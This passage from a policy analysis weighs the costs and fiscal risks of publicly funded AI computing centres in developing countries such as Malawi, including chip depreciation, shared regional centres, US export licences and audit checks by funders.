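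Delays would raise these costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that getting power quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. Its model covers large commercial sites, but a small public centre has the same problem. If 1,000 chips sit unused for a year because there is no grid connection, the centre loses a fifth of their working life, a loss of $8.4 million including networking and storage.

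### The fiscal objection

Some development economists think that owning hardware is the wrong goal for poor countries. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026), Grigorian argues that governments with high public debt have little room for expensive AI industrial policies. Governments often measure the full cost of such policies badly. Grigorian thinks adopting AI is a better opportunity, which means improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use the technology productively.

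Government budgets are tight. Sirimanne and Tesfachew report in *How developing countries can make the most of AI* that wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. They advise governments to use the advanced models that already exist. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's say governments must choose between taking on more fiscal risk now and waiting longer for the gains from AI, according to Fortune (2026).

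For $7.3 million, a tenth of the centre's cost, Malawi could instead buy about 24 billion AI answers at the 30 cents per thousand reported in the study of teachers in Sierra Leone. That is more than 1,000 answers for every person in the country, far more than Malawi could use, because most people lack a good connection and many lack electricity. This supports the objection, since the money would do more good if it were spent first on phones, power and training.

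The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends "small AI", cheap tools that reach people by text message, voice call or basic phone. The Center for Global Development similarly warns that physical infrastructure in Africa is slow to bring benefits, while donors give too little attention to the phone lines people already have.

Chips also lose value faster than almost anything else a government buys. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, hardware as fast as the centre's $42 million purchase will cost about $7.4 million five years later. A country that borrowed the $42 million over ten years would still owe half when the chips were due for replacement.

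A grant would avoid the debt, but someone would still have to pay about $6.2 million a year for space, maintenance, electricity and staff once the donors left. Hospitals have had the same problem with medical equipment, much of it donated. A 2011 study of inventories from 16 developing countries found that about 40% of the equipment was out of service. A GPU cluster needs specialists and spare parts at least as much as an X-ray machine does.

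The UN plan also suggests that creditors cancel debt if the debtor country spends the same amount on AI. This helps only if the country would otherwise have paid the debt. A government that was going to default gains no cash when a creditor forgives $73 million, but it would have to find $73 million for a data centre.

### What would outlast the chips

Supporters of public computing reply that the hardware wears out first, while the building, the power connection and the engineers remain. They add that replacements become cheaper because of the same fall in prices that makes old chips worthless.

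Sharing also makes it easier to keep the chips in use. Five universities might each have enough work to use 1,000 chips 10% of the time. Five separate centres would be a poor investment, but one shared centre with 1,000 chips would be in use half the time and cost less than renting. Okolo and Raji describe talented researchers leaving for countries with better pay and resources, and a regional centre could give some of them a reason to stay.

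SESAME, a particle accelerator in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for research, shows that even hostile neighbours can share an expensive machine. Its members include Egypt, Iran, Israel and Pakistan. The project began with parts of a retired accelerator from Berlin and opened in 2017, after nearly two decades of effort. Electricity bills were a serious burden until the European Union paid for a solar power plant, which opened in 2019. An AI centre could not take two decades to set up, because its first chips would be obsolete before they were used.

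Skills and data do not depend on a particular chip. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI finds that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A test set written by Chichewa speakers would let Malawi check every new model for years and would cost far less than a data centre. This reply therefore supports spending on people more clearly than spending on 1,000 GPUs.

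Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, challenges the idea that adopting AI is enough. Proenca argues that if machines eventually do most valuable work, their owners will get most of the income, so poor countries should try to own more of them. But this future may not arrive, and Proenca wants local firms to own productive machines such as robots. A university computing cluster would contribute to that only indirectly.

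The two sides partly agree. Even the World Bank, which tells countries not to build giant models, says that importing AI tools is not enough and wants countries to build up skills and infrastructure steadily. The fiscal objection is strong when a heavily indebted country borrows to buy 1,000 chips, but much weaker for a grant for 64 chips or a regional centre whose users have already shown, by renting computing capacity, that they can keep it busy.

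### Licences and checks for funded centres

A grant does not change whether a data centre needs an American licence for its chips. A fund could ordinarily put 1,000 H100s in Malawi without a licence, but not in Egypt or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The licence requirement matters for Raxio, whose loan from the International Finance Corporation helps finance data centres in the Congo.

In Brazil or Indonesia, a fund could avoid the licence by paying an American company to own and run the chips, but that company would also gain much of the experience. The UN plan allows countries only two to four years to reach their goals, so a six-month wait for a licence would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

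A regional centre could help researchers whose own countries cannot import the chips. For example, a Kenyan-owned centre in Nairobi with 1,000 H100s could give Congolese, Somali and South Sudanese users access to about 760 of them before reaching the November 2026 rule's threshold, unless separate sanctions applied. With Nvidia's newer B200s, the limit would be about 330 chips.

Funders are well placed to supply some of the checks that American officials want. They already audit projects, and the big development banks recognize one another's bans on companies that commit fraud, so a banned company can lose access to several lenders. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN plan uses as a model, releases money as recipients meet targets and has its own inspector general. An AI fund could count the chips every quarter, run location checks and withhold the next payment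 if any were missing.

The fund could also keep legal ownership of the chips and lend them to the centre. Otherwise, poorly paid staff might be tempted to sell them, since the centre's servers would fetch about $21 million even used. Setting aside 1% of the five-year cost for security would provide $730,000, enough for regular inspections and a trusted server nearby to check where the chips are.

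Auditors who can trace missing money would need new skills to detect that a customer in Nairobi was secretly working for a company in Shanghai. Some funders may also refuse to enforce American rules. China is a shareholder in the World Bank and a member of the African Development Bank, and would probably object if either reported Chinese users to Washington. A fund could avoid some of this conflict by applying the same published rules to every user and giving its audit reports to both the host government and the United States. The Commerce Department would still have to decide whether those reports justified a faster licence, and so far it has offered no such arrangement.
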